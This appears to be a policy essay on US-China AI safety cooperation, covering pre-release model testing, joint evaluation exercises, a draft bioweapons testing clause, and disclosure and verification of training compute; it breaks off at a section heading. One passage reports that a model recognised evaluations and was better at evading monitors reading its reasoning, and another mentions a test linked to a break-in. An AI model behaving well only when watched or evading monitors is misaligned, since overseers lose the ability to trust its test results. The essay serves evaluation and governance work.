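CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. CAISI had previously found that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, trailed the US frontier by about eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026). GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved building working attacks on software and had no malicious framing.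 It answered sensitive questions about biology less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

A case from July suggests that governments could test open models after launch but before developers publish the weights. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. In between, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly tested the model's hacking ability (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported on 24 July that the model scored 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models. If the score had been alarming, Moonshot would still have had three days to withhold the weights.

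China can't do the same to the leading American models, because their developers keep the weights secret and don't offer the models in mainland China.

### From comparing notes to testing each other's models

In Bessent's version, officials and researchers from the two countries would explain to each other how they choose test questions, score the answers and organise a *red team*, a group that tries to make a model misbehave. Each government could check little beyond whether the meeting took place and who came.

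Ten governments' testing institutes, including CAISI, already exchange methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China is not a member, but it can read what the network publishes. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the network's first guide, covers tests that software can run and score by itself. It leaves out red-teaming, tests of AI agents and *human uplift* studies, which measure whether people do a task better with a model than with an alternative such as an internet search. These three methods are among the most useful for judging whether a model can help with hacking or pathogens. A US-China exchange would add the most by covering them, but sharing them carelessly would also give away the most information.

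Under a somewhat stronger commitment, each government would have its own country's models tested by its own rules and send the other a list of those models. China could agree to this and change almost nothing. The United States would need a law to cover companies that don't volunteer. Both could comply while testing for different things, such as banned content in one country and hacking in the other. The list would still have some value, because inspectors could choose models from it.

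The two sides could instead agree on one test, run it separately and exchange summaries. Where a model's weights are public, the side receiving a summary can check it by running the same test on the model and comparing scores. CAISI did something similar with GLM-5.2, repeating two of Z.ai's published results to make sure it had set the model up properly. Beijing could check American open models this way but not the closed ones, which matter more.

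In the strongest version, the other government or a third party tests the model directly. The developer can keep the weights on its own computers and let testers send questions to the model, as long as the testers can also use a version with the safeguards off. Even then, the testers learn how capable the model is, and the developer learns from their questions what they are worried about.

CAISI has that kind of access to American models, but Beijing would hardly accept it as neutral. CAISI (2026) says it will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. UK AISI tests Chinese models alongside CAISI, which probably rules it out too. Singapore's institute is a better candidate, although it belongs to the same network.

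| Promise | What each side hands over | What the other side could check | What could leak | Closest existing practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange methods | Test designs and advice on scoring | That the meeting took place | Techniques that also improve models | The network's guides |
| Test own models by own rules | A list of tested models | Whether released models are on the list | Very little | Chinese registration; American voluntary testing |
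| Run an agreed test and exchange summaries | Scores, settings and dates | Scores of models with public weights | How capable each model is | The network's joint exercises |
| Let an outsider test | Access to the model | The result itself | The model's abilities; its weights, if security fails | CAISI's tests of unreleased American models |

### What the joint exercises found

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has published three joint testing exercises, which are the closest thing to a trial of a commitment based on agreed tests. CAISI led the pilot in November 2024 with the British and Singaporean institutes. The network reports that members tested a model on two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, and compared how their methods affected the results.

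In February 2025 Singapore, Japan and Britain led an exercise to test whether models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The exercise's full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), has separate chapters on Mandarin and Cantonese. American and Chinese testers who wanted something harmless to practise on together could start with that material.

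The July 2025 exercise tested AI agents, and the United States did not take part. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that Singapore led the first of two parts, which gave two models about 1,500 tasks in nine languages to see whether they would leak sensitive information or assist fraud. In English, the agents behaved safely in about 40 percent of cases. The highest score for either model in any language was about 57 percent, compared with around 99 percent in an earlier exercise that tested conversation. The tasks and models differed, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a model that is safe in conversation may still behave unsafely as an agent.

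Two other AI models graded the results, and people checked the grades. The models' grades differed from the human ones in about 23 and 28 percent of cases, usually because the models were too lenient. If two governments exchanged AI-graded scores, the choice of grading model could decide whether a borderline model passed.

In the other half, Britain, Australia and the European Union's AI Office ran the same hacking tests on two models. They began with identical settings and changed one at a time. One model got worse as the testers raised its *temperature*, a setting for how random its answers are, while the other hardly changed. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process made almost no difference. But software faults interfered with 13 to 40 percent of the tasks the models failed, so some of the scores may have been too low.

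These friendly governments compared methods openly, with no release depending on the results, and still needed several rounds to align their settings. Washington and Beijing should expect this to take longer. A summary that gives a score without the settings would be nearly useless.

The exercises also show that a country can contribute to a test without controlling it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviews the published record of what each institute did and finds that in every exercise, the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the 2025 agent tests, but according to the reports, Singapore's side ran them. The documents don't show whether Kenya wanted this arrangement. Neither Washington nor Beijing would accept Kenya's role, so both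 would need to write questions and run models in any test they agreed on.

Adan and colleagues found no published exercise later than July 2025. The network has since put its effort into written guidance.

### Why a pass may mean little

A low score can mean that a model is harmless or that testers made too little effort to get its best performance. This effort, called *elicitation*, includes finding the right instructions, supplying tools and allowing enough attempts. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower on mathematics when CAISI tested it without the instructions that Z.ai recommends.

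The number of attempts can greatly affect what a test finds. Suppose a model gives a usable answer to a dangerous question 5 percent of the time. A tester who asks once will probably not get a usable answer. One who asks ten times has a 40 percent chance of getting at least one, and one who asks 50 times has a 92 percent chance. All three could truthfully report that they had tested the model.

A government that wants its companies to release models quickly has a reason to test them in ways that understate what they can do. Requiring each side to also run an ordinary science test, with the same settings as the safety tests, and report the score would partly address this. If the model scores far below what its developer advertises, the other side knows that the testing was careless or deliberately weak.

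Some models also recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's own report on how it tested the model, found that the model showed more signs of recognising evaluations. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026). If a model behaves well because it has noticed the test, its score is weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards. UK AISI advises making tasks and tools realistic, which should reduce the chance that models notice, but realistic tests are harder to build and to standardise between two countries.

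Tests can also overstate a model's danger. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network, and the British and American institutes concluded that it was "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems". But the network had a deliberate way in and no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

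Test results also go out of date. A car stays much as it was when it was crash-tested, but developers update models after release and users discover new things to do with them, as Singer points out. If a model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can respond by adding a filter or withdrawing the model, but nobody can withdraw published weights. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can also remove the safeguards, so CAISI treats its safeguard results for GLM-5.2 as showing only how easy the model is to misuse by typing requests. The most important test of an open model is therefore one done without safeguards, before the weights are published.

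### "AI safety in parallel"

Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, doubts that binding agreements are possible yet. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own models safer because that serves its own security, whatever the other does. Through talks, each side could learn better methods from the other, including ways to test whether a model can design new pathogens or evade human control. Talks would also give each side a sense of how seriously the other takes the risks, and so less reason to assume that its rival is racing ahead without precautions.

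None of this requires the two sides to trust each other. If Chinese officials say they test for a danger, the Americans can't simply believe them, but a few hours of detailed questions will often show whether anyone has thought hard about it. In Vincent Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026), former American officials make the related argument that safety talks would show Washington China's advances and weaknesses. Beijing would also learn about America's at the same meetings.

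Sheehan does not want the talks to become a negotiation in which China offers more safety in return for chips. Singer, also at Carnegie, rejects "chips for safety" too. Sheehan thinks a government that tests models only as a concession will do it badly, and that seems right because it is easy to run a test half-heartedly.

The proposal works less well when safety conflicts with competitive advantage, as when one country would have to hold back a model while the other releases one. Sheehan accepts that his approach could prove insufficient and says the two countries would then have to adapt quickly. But binding terms take a long time to negotiate, so a government that waits for proof that parallel efforts have failed may start too late. There is also some risk of mistaking officials' knowledge of tests for action, because they can describe tests that no company has to run.

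### Which exchanges would spread capability

Sheehan's rule of thumb for what to share is that Americans should probably want even an adversary to use a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. But nobody can measure those percentages beforehand.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes how safety work can also make models more capable. Some techniques serve both purposes from the start. Training a model on human ratings of its answers, for example, can teach it to be harmless, to be useful or to follow Communist Party ideology. Other work can be repurposed, as when questions written to measure a model's hacking ability are used to train it to hack. Research into how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which would be especially useful to Chinese companies short of chips.

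Even if nothing leaks, making a technology safer can also lead people to take more risks with it. During the Cold War, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the technology of permissive action links, which are locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. It withheld the technology from Pakistan, partly because American officials feared that a country with better control over its weapons would keep them closer to launch. China might likewise put a more reliable model into its weapons sooner.

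RAND concludes that it is safer to talk about risk-management procedures, red lines, incident reporting and how to run a testing institute than about technical methods. It considers the objection that China's researchers will find most of these methods anyway, and replies that a delay of a few months could still matter if progress speeds up.

When RAND published that analysis in January 2025, it thought the United States clearly led in technical safety work. That premise has weakened, because the Shanghai AI Laboratory has since produced tests that Clark found comparable to Anthropic's, and Sheehan thinks future advances in testing could just as well come from China. The United States might therefore gain more from a technical exchange than RAND assumed. If talks stay non-technical, officials can also agree on a red line and still have no common way of telling whether a model has crossed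 it.

RAND's worry about repurposed tests is harder to dismiss, but it applies to the questions more than to the method. A rival would learn very little from hearing that testers asked 300 questions ten times each with the safeguards off, but it might learn a lot from the questions and their model answers. Canada's testing institute similarly wants evaluators to publish their aims and methods but withhold sensitive biological and hacking datasets and effective ways around safeguards, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singer would also withhold specialist biological knowledge that developers feed into their models, and would have the companies help decide what is sensitive.

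### A draft clause on biological weapons

AI help with biological weapons is a sensible subject for a first testing commitment, since the experts Kimmel surveyed ranked it among the most promising topics. A clause might read as follows.

1. *Models covered.* The clause covers any general-purpose model that does at least as well as a named reference model on the public science tests in Annex A. The two governments update the annex every January.
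2. *Duty to test.* Each government ensures that its testing body tests every covered model developed in its country before the developer offers it to the public or publishes its weights. The body repeats the test after any major update.
3. *The question.* With safeguards on, and again with them off, does the model give people without biological training substantially more help than an internet search in making or spreading a pathogen listed in Annex B? The annex defines "substantially" as a score, in both languages.
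4. *Bodies.* CAISI tests American models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory tests Chinese models under a written mandate from the CAC.
5. *Evidence exchanged.* Within 14 days of a model's release, the testing body sends the other a summary. It gives the model's version, the dates, the settings, the number of questions and attempts, the scores, and the model's result on one public science test with the same settings. It does not include questions, answers, weights or ways around safeguards.
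6. *Review.* By 1 December 2027, and every year after that, the two bodies meet in Singapore. Each reads the full test records, apart from the most dangerous questions, for five released models that it has chosen from the other's list.
7. *If a model fails.* If it fails with safeguards off, the developer may not publish the weights. It may offer the model as a service once the version with safeguards passes.
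8. *If a government fails.* If a summary is 30 days late, the other government may withhold its own summaries and publish any test results it has for that model.

The first item covers models based on their ability rather than their training compute, so that it includes capable smaller models. This requires somebody to keep the reference tests hard enough. Answering the question in the third item requires a human uplift study, which is slow and expensive, so the testing bodies would probably screen models with automated questions first and recruit people only when a model scored high. CAISI already has a private set of biology questions, but it measures whether a model answers and in how much detail, not whether the answer is correct, so a model that gives detailed but wrong answers could look more dangerous than one that gives brief, accurate ones.

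Beijing would object to the seventh item, because the ban on publishing weights would fall mainly on Chinese companies, while an American company could keep selling access to an equally capable model behind a filter. The item treats the two differently because publishing weights is riskier, but Chinese negotiators may not accept that reasoning. Washington would first need a law that lets it block the release of a model that fails a test. The clause also doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally.

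The fifth item is the weakest. A testing body could ask each question only once, report a reassuring score and still comply with the clause as written. The public science result would expose a tester who was careless throughout, but not one who worked hard on the science test and gave up early on the biology. CAISI could check a Chinese model with public weights by running its own test. For a closed American model, Beijing would have only the summary and, if it had chosen that model for the yearly review, CAISI's own records. Singapore's institute could narrow this gap by testing one American model a year, chosen by Beijing, through remote access that leaves the weights in place. OpenAI or Anthropic would then have to give a foreign government's testers access to a version of their best model with the safeguards off.

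## A commitment to disclose training runs

A promise to test models before release does not cover models a company keeps for its own use. The two governments could cover those too by telling each other about large training runs, whether or not a release follows. No company would have to stop or slow down. Each side would get some warning of what the other is building, and inspectors would get a list of models, which they now lack.

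Governments have exchanged notices of this kind before. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other the date, launch area and impact area of long-range missile launches at least 24 hours ahead. China made a similar agreement with Russia in 2009, and gave the United States some advance notice of a missile test over the Pacific in September 2024. But a training run inside an ordinary data centre is much easier to hide than a missile launch, which satellites would soon detect.

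### What a declaration could contain

The table fills in a declaration for an imaginary run on 20,000 chips.

| Item | Example entry | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | A named company | Whom to watch |
| Place | A data centre in Texas | A target for spies or saboteurs |
| Dates | 1 March to 8 June 2027 | Roughly when the next model will arrive |
| Chips | 20,000, of a named type | The developer's resources and suppliers |
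| Training compute | About 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | How large the effort is next to a rival's |
| Purpose | A general-purpose model | Very little |
| Safety plan | Tests for hacking and biological misuse, three times during the run | Which dangers the developer expects |

The purpose of a training run is the least useful entry in a disclosure. Outsiders cannot observe it, just as they cannot observe the intent behind a cyber theft, and a company could write "general-purpose model" for almost any large run.

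The safety plan is more promising because it specifies tests and their timing. In The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, the technology analyst Poe Zhao says that a Chinese standards committee's latest safety framework asks developers to check safety during training. The framework is only guidance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a stronger measure for American companies, an independent evaluator inside the laboratory with continuing access to its training systems. Neither country currently requires such an evaluator.

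A declaration could also be much vaguer than the example. The developer could give a month instead of a date, a province or state instead of an address, and a range such as "10²⁵ to 10²⁶" instead of an exact figure. The other government would still learn that a large run was coming.

### When it would be due, and to whom

Notice before the run gives the most warning. With a 60-day rule, the example declaration would be due by 31 December 2026. Companies change their plans, so the rule would have to let them amend or cancel a notice without penalty. Otherwise they would wait to give notice until they were certain, which might be the day before the run started.

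A notice during the run could go out automatically when the total compute used passes an agreed figure. It would be more accurate than a notice sent beforehand but would give less warning. A notice sent afterwards could state the actual total and list any later training. The best arrangement is probably a short notice beforehand and a correction at the end, with an extra notice in between if the run grows well beyond the plan.

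Developers would report to their own government, which would pass on an agreed part of the information. Sending everything directly to the other government would be simpler, but few companies would accept it. Publishing the declarations would let researchers look for omissions, but it would also give the information to every competitor. The governments could instead deposit sealed declarations with a third country and open them only if a dispute arose, which would protect secrets well but provide no warning.

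### Estimating training compute

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The totals are so large that laws write them as powers of ten, such as 10²⁵, which is a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

A developer that has settled on a design can estimate the total from the model's size and data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

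Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. Processing one token takes two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more.

Meta trained Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports that Austria's regulator arrived at the same figure.

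Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count toward the training compute. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. Its main training, on 14.8 trillion tokens, therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Putting all 671 billion parameters into the formula would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 18 times the correct figure.

An official who knows nothing about the model's design can start from the hardware:

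training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' top speed that the run actually achieves. Suppose the 20,000 chips in the example can each do 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the run achieves 40 percent of that for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is about seven times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵, which the run would pass on its fifteenth day. It is below the 10²⁶ threshold in American laws, which the same chips would take about 145 days to reach.

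The result is sensitive to the inputs. At 60 percent utilisation, the run would just exceed 10²⁶. It would also exceed 10²⁶ if the developer doubled the chips' speed by using less precise arithmetic. EU guidance counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, and accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 percent. The United States and China would need similar rules, or two honest developers could report different totals for identical runs.

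### Reporting duties that exist already

Several governments have written reporting rules for large models, but most apply when a company offers a model to the public.

| Rule | What triggers it | What the developer must report | Position in December 2026 | Does it cover the example run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Current and planned training, security of the weights, test results | Trump rescinded it in January 2025 | No |
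| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks | In force, with fines since August 2026 | Yes, if the model is for the EU market |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP, with the main duties for developers earning over $500 million a year | Safety framework, a report on each new model, serious incidents | In force since January 2026 | No, unless later training takes it over the line |
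| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California's | Safety framework, incidents within 72 hours | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Same as California |
| Chinese filing rules | A public AI service in mainland China that could influence opinion | Security assessment and registration | In force | Only if the model is for such a service |

The 2023 order came closest to what a US-China declaration would need. It also required companies to report the location of any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, equal to 100,000 of the chips in the example. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting reports every quarter, but it had not finalized that rule when Trump rescinded the order.

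Of the laws in the table now in force, only the EU's requires notice because of a run's size. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the two-week period for giving notice begins when the developer reaches the threshold or learns that it will. Companies reserve chips well ahead, so they usually know before training starts. The developer must report how much compute it expects to use and how it made the estimate, but not where or when the run will take place.

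The EU has begun to use its powers under the AI Act. A July 2026 law delayed other parts of the Act but not the duties for these models, The National Law Review reports. In late August the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal questions, some about security and outside testing, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Chinese companies were among the recipients, the Arabic news site Arab48 reported. The EU can question developers from both countries because they want to sell in Europe. It could end up with better records of American and Chinese training runs than either government has of the other's, but it has no authority over models kept off the European market.

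The US state laws focus on safety plans and accidents. But in California, the largest developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which is more than most rules require. An Illinois law will add independent audits from January 2028.

China's filing rules let regulators learn a lot about a run afterwards, but they set no compute threshold and don't require advance notice.

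Neither national government has a rule requiring developers to report the training runs it might promise to disclose. Beijing could probably create one by administrative order. Washington would be safer with a law, since a new president revoked the 2023 reporting requirement by executive order.

### Why a fixed threshold ages

A compute threshold set in 2026 will soon cover the wrong models, partly because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) lists two models that were near the frontier in 2025, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. Both are below the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the compute needed for a given level of capability halved every eight months, a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP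 today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁴ in two years. Meanwhile, as chips get cheaper, many unremarkable models will pass 10²⁵ FLOP and trigger unnecessary notices.

Training also continues after the main run. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts many problems and the developer's software rewards the better attempts. Generating an attempt takes about two operations per parameter for each token. A model with 50 billion active parameters that wrote 100 trillion tokens of practice answers would use another 10²⁵ FLOP, enough on its own to reach the EU threshold. The formula based on model size and data doesn't include this compute, so it has to be added separately. Under EU guidance it counts toward the total, even for answers that the developer throws away. A bilateral rule could require a new notice whenever the total had grown by, say, a third.

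The training total excludes computing done when a model is used. Yet a model often does better on hard problems when it has longer to work on them, and a company can run hundreds of copies at once, as OpenAI did in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Declaring large clusters would reveal some of this capacity, which a declaration limited to training runs would omit.

Another gap comes from *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers and cheaply acquires some of that model's ability. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distill American models. China called the accusation groundless, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. EU guidance doesn't count the compute used to train the stronger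 model toward the distilled model's total. A declaration could include which models supplied the answers, but a company that had used them without permission would be unlikely to disclose it.

Developers can also divide a training run among several sites. Splitting one among thousands of small sites is still impractical, and the largest successful attempt reached about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Using three or four big data centres is far more realistic, and some of them might be abroad. The 2023 order's cluster rule counted the chips in a single data centre, so a company could have stayed below the threshold by spreading them out. A better rule would add up all the computing power used to train one model, wherever the chips are.

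These are good reasons to revise the threshold every year and to pair it with a test of the model's abilities. The EU has a similar arrangement: the Commission must update the threshold when necessary and can designate a dangerous model that falls below it. But a notice sent before training begins can't rely on such a test, because the model doesn't exist yet. Planned compute is one of the few facts available at that point, and it is hard to see what would replace it.

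### Why Beijing might refuse

China has less reason to disclose its training runs while it is behind the United States. Kimmel compares AI with nuclear weapons, where he sees Beijing racing for parity instead of negotiating limits from a weaker position. The same reluctance would apply to declaring training runs, since a declaration could show how few advanced chips Chinese developers have, or how well they manage without them.

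The entry for chips is especially awkward because of Washington's November limits on the chips that Chinese companies can rent abroad. American export officials could use a list of each run's chips and their locations to decide where to look next. A developer using smuggled chips would have to admit it or lie. The United States could promise not to use declarations for export enforcement, but Congress would dislike that promise and Beijing might not believe it. Disclosing only the total compute would avoid much of the problem, but that figure would be harder to check.

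In a post ahead of the September talks, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV asked why China should disclose risks before the United States had investigated its own companies and submitted them to outside audits. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) replies that this demand is mostly met, pointing to state investigations of OpenAI and the coming audits in Illinois. That seems generous to the United States, since the audits don't start until 2028 and the federal testing framework was still secret in September.

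### Why Washington might refuse

After the September summit, Trump objected to opening up to China on the grounds that the United States was ahead "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half" (AP, *China, US agree to establish AI safety channel, continue trade and military*, 2026).

Both countries can already estimate the size of the lead by testing released models, but a declaration would also help explain where the lead comes from. If an American company's next model were much better but had used no more compute than the last, Chinese researchers would know that a better method existed and was worth looking for. They could also use the declared dates to estimate how long they had to find it.

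American companies would also worry that a leak from either government could reveal their plans to each other. OpenAI, for example, would like to know when Anthropic's next run begins. Military runs are harder still to cover, because neither defence ministry is likely to agree to include them, but exempting them would let a developer avoid disclosure by moving a sensitive project into a defence programme.

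Declaring broad ranges and limiting access to a few officials would both reduce these losses. But the more closely both sides guard the declarations, the harder it is for anyone outside government to spot an omission.

### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for mutual disclosure goes far beyond notices. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called Plan A, in which the two governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The group's *AI 2040* presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

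In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, describes how it would work. The two countries would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. They would locate all existing chips, using customer records and the huge power needs of large data centres, and move them to licensed sites where each side's auditors could see what the other was doing. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, developers would also publish their designs, training methods and safety techniques, while the data centres that serve customers would stay private.

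The authors estimate that the governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. In a country with two million advanced chips, the other 1.5 percent would be 30,000, enough to finish the training run in the 20,000-chip example in about 67 days. The authors accept this because they calculate that a hidden project of that size would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. That margin depends on progress in algorithms staying slow, and Alexander concedes that no such deal could work once a dangerous model can be trained on a university's computers.

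Critics mostly attack the politics. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can't create a bargain that both sides want. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington would reject. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. He also doubts that the scheme removes the need for trust, since each side would still have to believe the other's first declaration of what it owns. He cites the plan's own estimates of a 3 to 15 percent chance that it happens and about a 48 percent chance that the agreement collapses or is seriously weakened within ten years.

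*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A makes everything visible but doesn't say how the two governments would decide what to forbid. In the scenario, American regulators think a Chinese discovery is dangerous, Chinese regulators disagree, and the two presidents bargain and shout until they settle it. A member of the Plan A team replied that this would still be better than today, when both governments might be unaware of the discovery. The critic also doubts that China expects to fall far enough behind to accept such intrusion. The team member conceded that a narrower gap would weaken the case for Beijing to join, but pointed out that it would also give Washington more reason to want a deal.

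Another danger is that if the deal fails, developers could race ahead with far more computing power than they have now. Plan A holds back software while countries keep adding chips, roughly a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, according to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*.

Some of this criticism doesn't apply to a simple duty to give notice, because it doesn't pause anything or require the two sides to agree on what is safe. But it also achieves much less, since a government that learned of an alarming run could ask questions but would have no right to an answer unless the agreement included one.

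Scher and colleagues, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would go further than Plan A. Their draft agreement bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires official approval and monitoring for training between 10²² and 10²⁴. The example run would be about 70 times the upper limit. They see declarations as a way to enforce a halt, so a government that accepted the declarations might reasonably wonder what it would be asked to accept next.

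### Pacing and smaller steps

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning US think tank, wants the two countries to discuss how to "pace the frontier". The phrase comes from an open letter signed by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies and later endorsed by OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither the letter nor the companies said how pacing would work.

Before the September talks, the think tank proposed an emergency line, a shared definition of a "genuine security threat", a working group on testing and restrictions, open publication of safety research, and a joint statement by the presidents. The proposal doesn't include a declaration of training runs, which is a gap because two governments can't sensibly agree on a pace without some measure of how fast each is going. Leaving it out may also be realistic. Bessent said on 8 September that a pause was impossible because China wouldn't join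 one, and Washington's opening idea for the talks, according to Reuters reporting that the think tank cites, was to ask companies to police themselves.

Friedman also prefers narrow steps, such as reciprocal notices and limited access to civilian clusters that each side has declared. Kokotajlo has moved somewhat toward this position. According to Rodriguez and Cox, he now thinks the United States should regulate its own developers first and then invite China to match the rules. Regulating first would answer CCTV's objection better than a promise of future audits, and it would give Washington the domestic reporting law it needs anyway. American companies would have to report with no assurance that Chinese ones would follow, but this disadvantage would be small if they reported only to their own government. Washington could then withhold the information from Beijing until it received something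 comparable.

As a simple first exchange, each government could send the other a list every six months of the training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP that it expected its developers to start in the next six months. Each entry would give the company, the country where the chips are and a range for the compute. The next list would correct the figures for runs that had finished. The lists would tell each side little that its intelligence agencies couldn't guess, but a government that left out a run would be making a false statement rather than just keeping a secret.

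A government could leave the run that mattered off its list of training runs. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) makes the general point that reports from developers can't replace outside checks. Without such checks, the lists would be most reliable for runs that neither side had much reason to hide.

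## Checking that disclosed training runs are true and complete

A government can mislead the other side by describing a training run falsely or by not disclosing it. Inspectors can check a description at the data centre where the run took place, but for an undisclosed run they first have to find the data centre.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) separate the problem of verifying declared uses of computing from that of detecting undeclared ones. They interviewed 18 experts and considered projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. They point out that a set of checks is only about as strong as its weakest part, because a government that wants to cheat will choose the method least likely to expose it. Perfect checks on declared runs would therefore achieve little if a government could easily hide a run altogether.

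### Counting chips and reading meters

The example run used 20,000 chips in Texas for 100 days. Chinese inspectors could begin by checking the serial numbers of chips in randomly chosen racks against the developer's list. Between visits, cameras and monitored exits would show whether anyone had moved chips in or out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that this kind of counting could start within a year. A determined government could fake serial numbers, so the inspectors would eventually want identifiers built into the chips, which might take one to three years. Inspectors would learn the size and layout of the site but nothing about the models, and they still wouldn't know what the chips had been used for.

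An electricity meter provides a little more evidence. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and the equipment around them draw about 130 megawatts, so 20,000 would draw about 26 megawatts. If the site drew that much for 160 days, the developer would have to explain the 60 days that the disclosed run doesn't cover.

But power use is a poor measure of how much computing was done. Baker and colleagues note that chips may achieve less than 1 percent of their top speed on one task and around 90 percent on another. Developers often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A run that needs 10²⁵ operations might therefore perform 1.5 × 10²⁵, and a meter can't show whether the extra operations repeated earlier calculations or trained another model.

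Network traffic can help distinguish training from everyday use. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly send each other updates to the model. Answering customers' questions takes only dozens of closely linked chips, or at most a few hundred. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry text answers but not the updates needed for a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code, and the two researchers think this too would take less than a year.

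The limit would hinder some legitimate services, such as generating video. It would also become less effective if developers learned to train with less communication. Reinforcement learning may already be a problem, since a model generating millions of practice answers looks much like one serving customers.

### How much computing is unexplained?

Inspectors can combine these measurements in an audit called *compute accounting*. They work out how much computing a site could have done, subtract the uses they have confirmed, and check whether enough is left for a hidden run.

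Over 180 days, the Texas site has 3.6 million chip-days available. The declared run uses 2 million, and the developer says the other 1.6 million went to customers. If inspectors can confirm only 90 percent of the customer use, 160,000 chip-days remain unexplained. At the speeds assumed earlier, that is enough for about 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below a reporting threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

The same method works much less well for a company with a million chips. Even 1 percent of its computing is about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP over six months, so leaving that much unexplained could hide nearly as much computing as the whole example run used. Accounts therefore need to be most exact for the largest developers, whose runs matter most. For this reason, Baker and colleagues think external measurements suit agreements that can tolerate sizeable errors.

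### Sealed records and random re-runs

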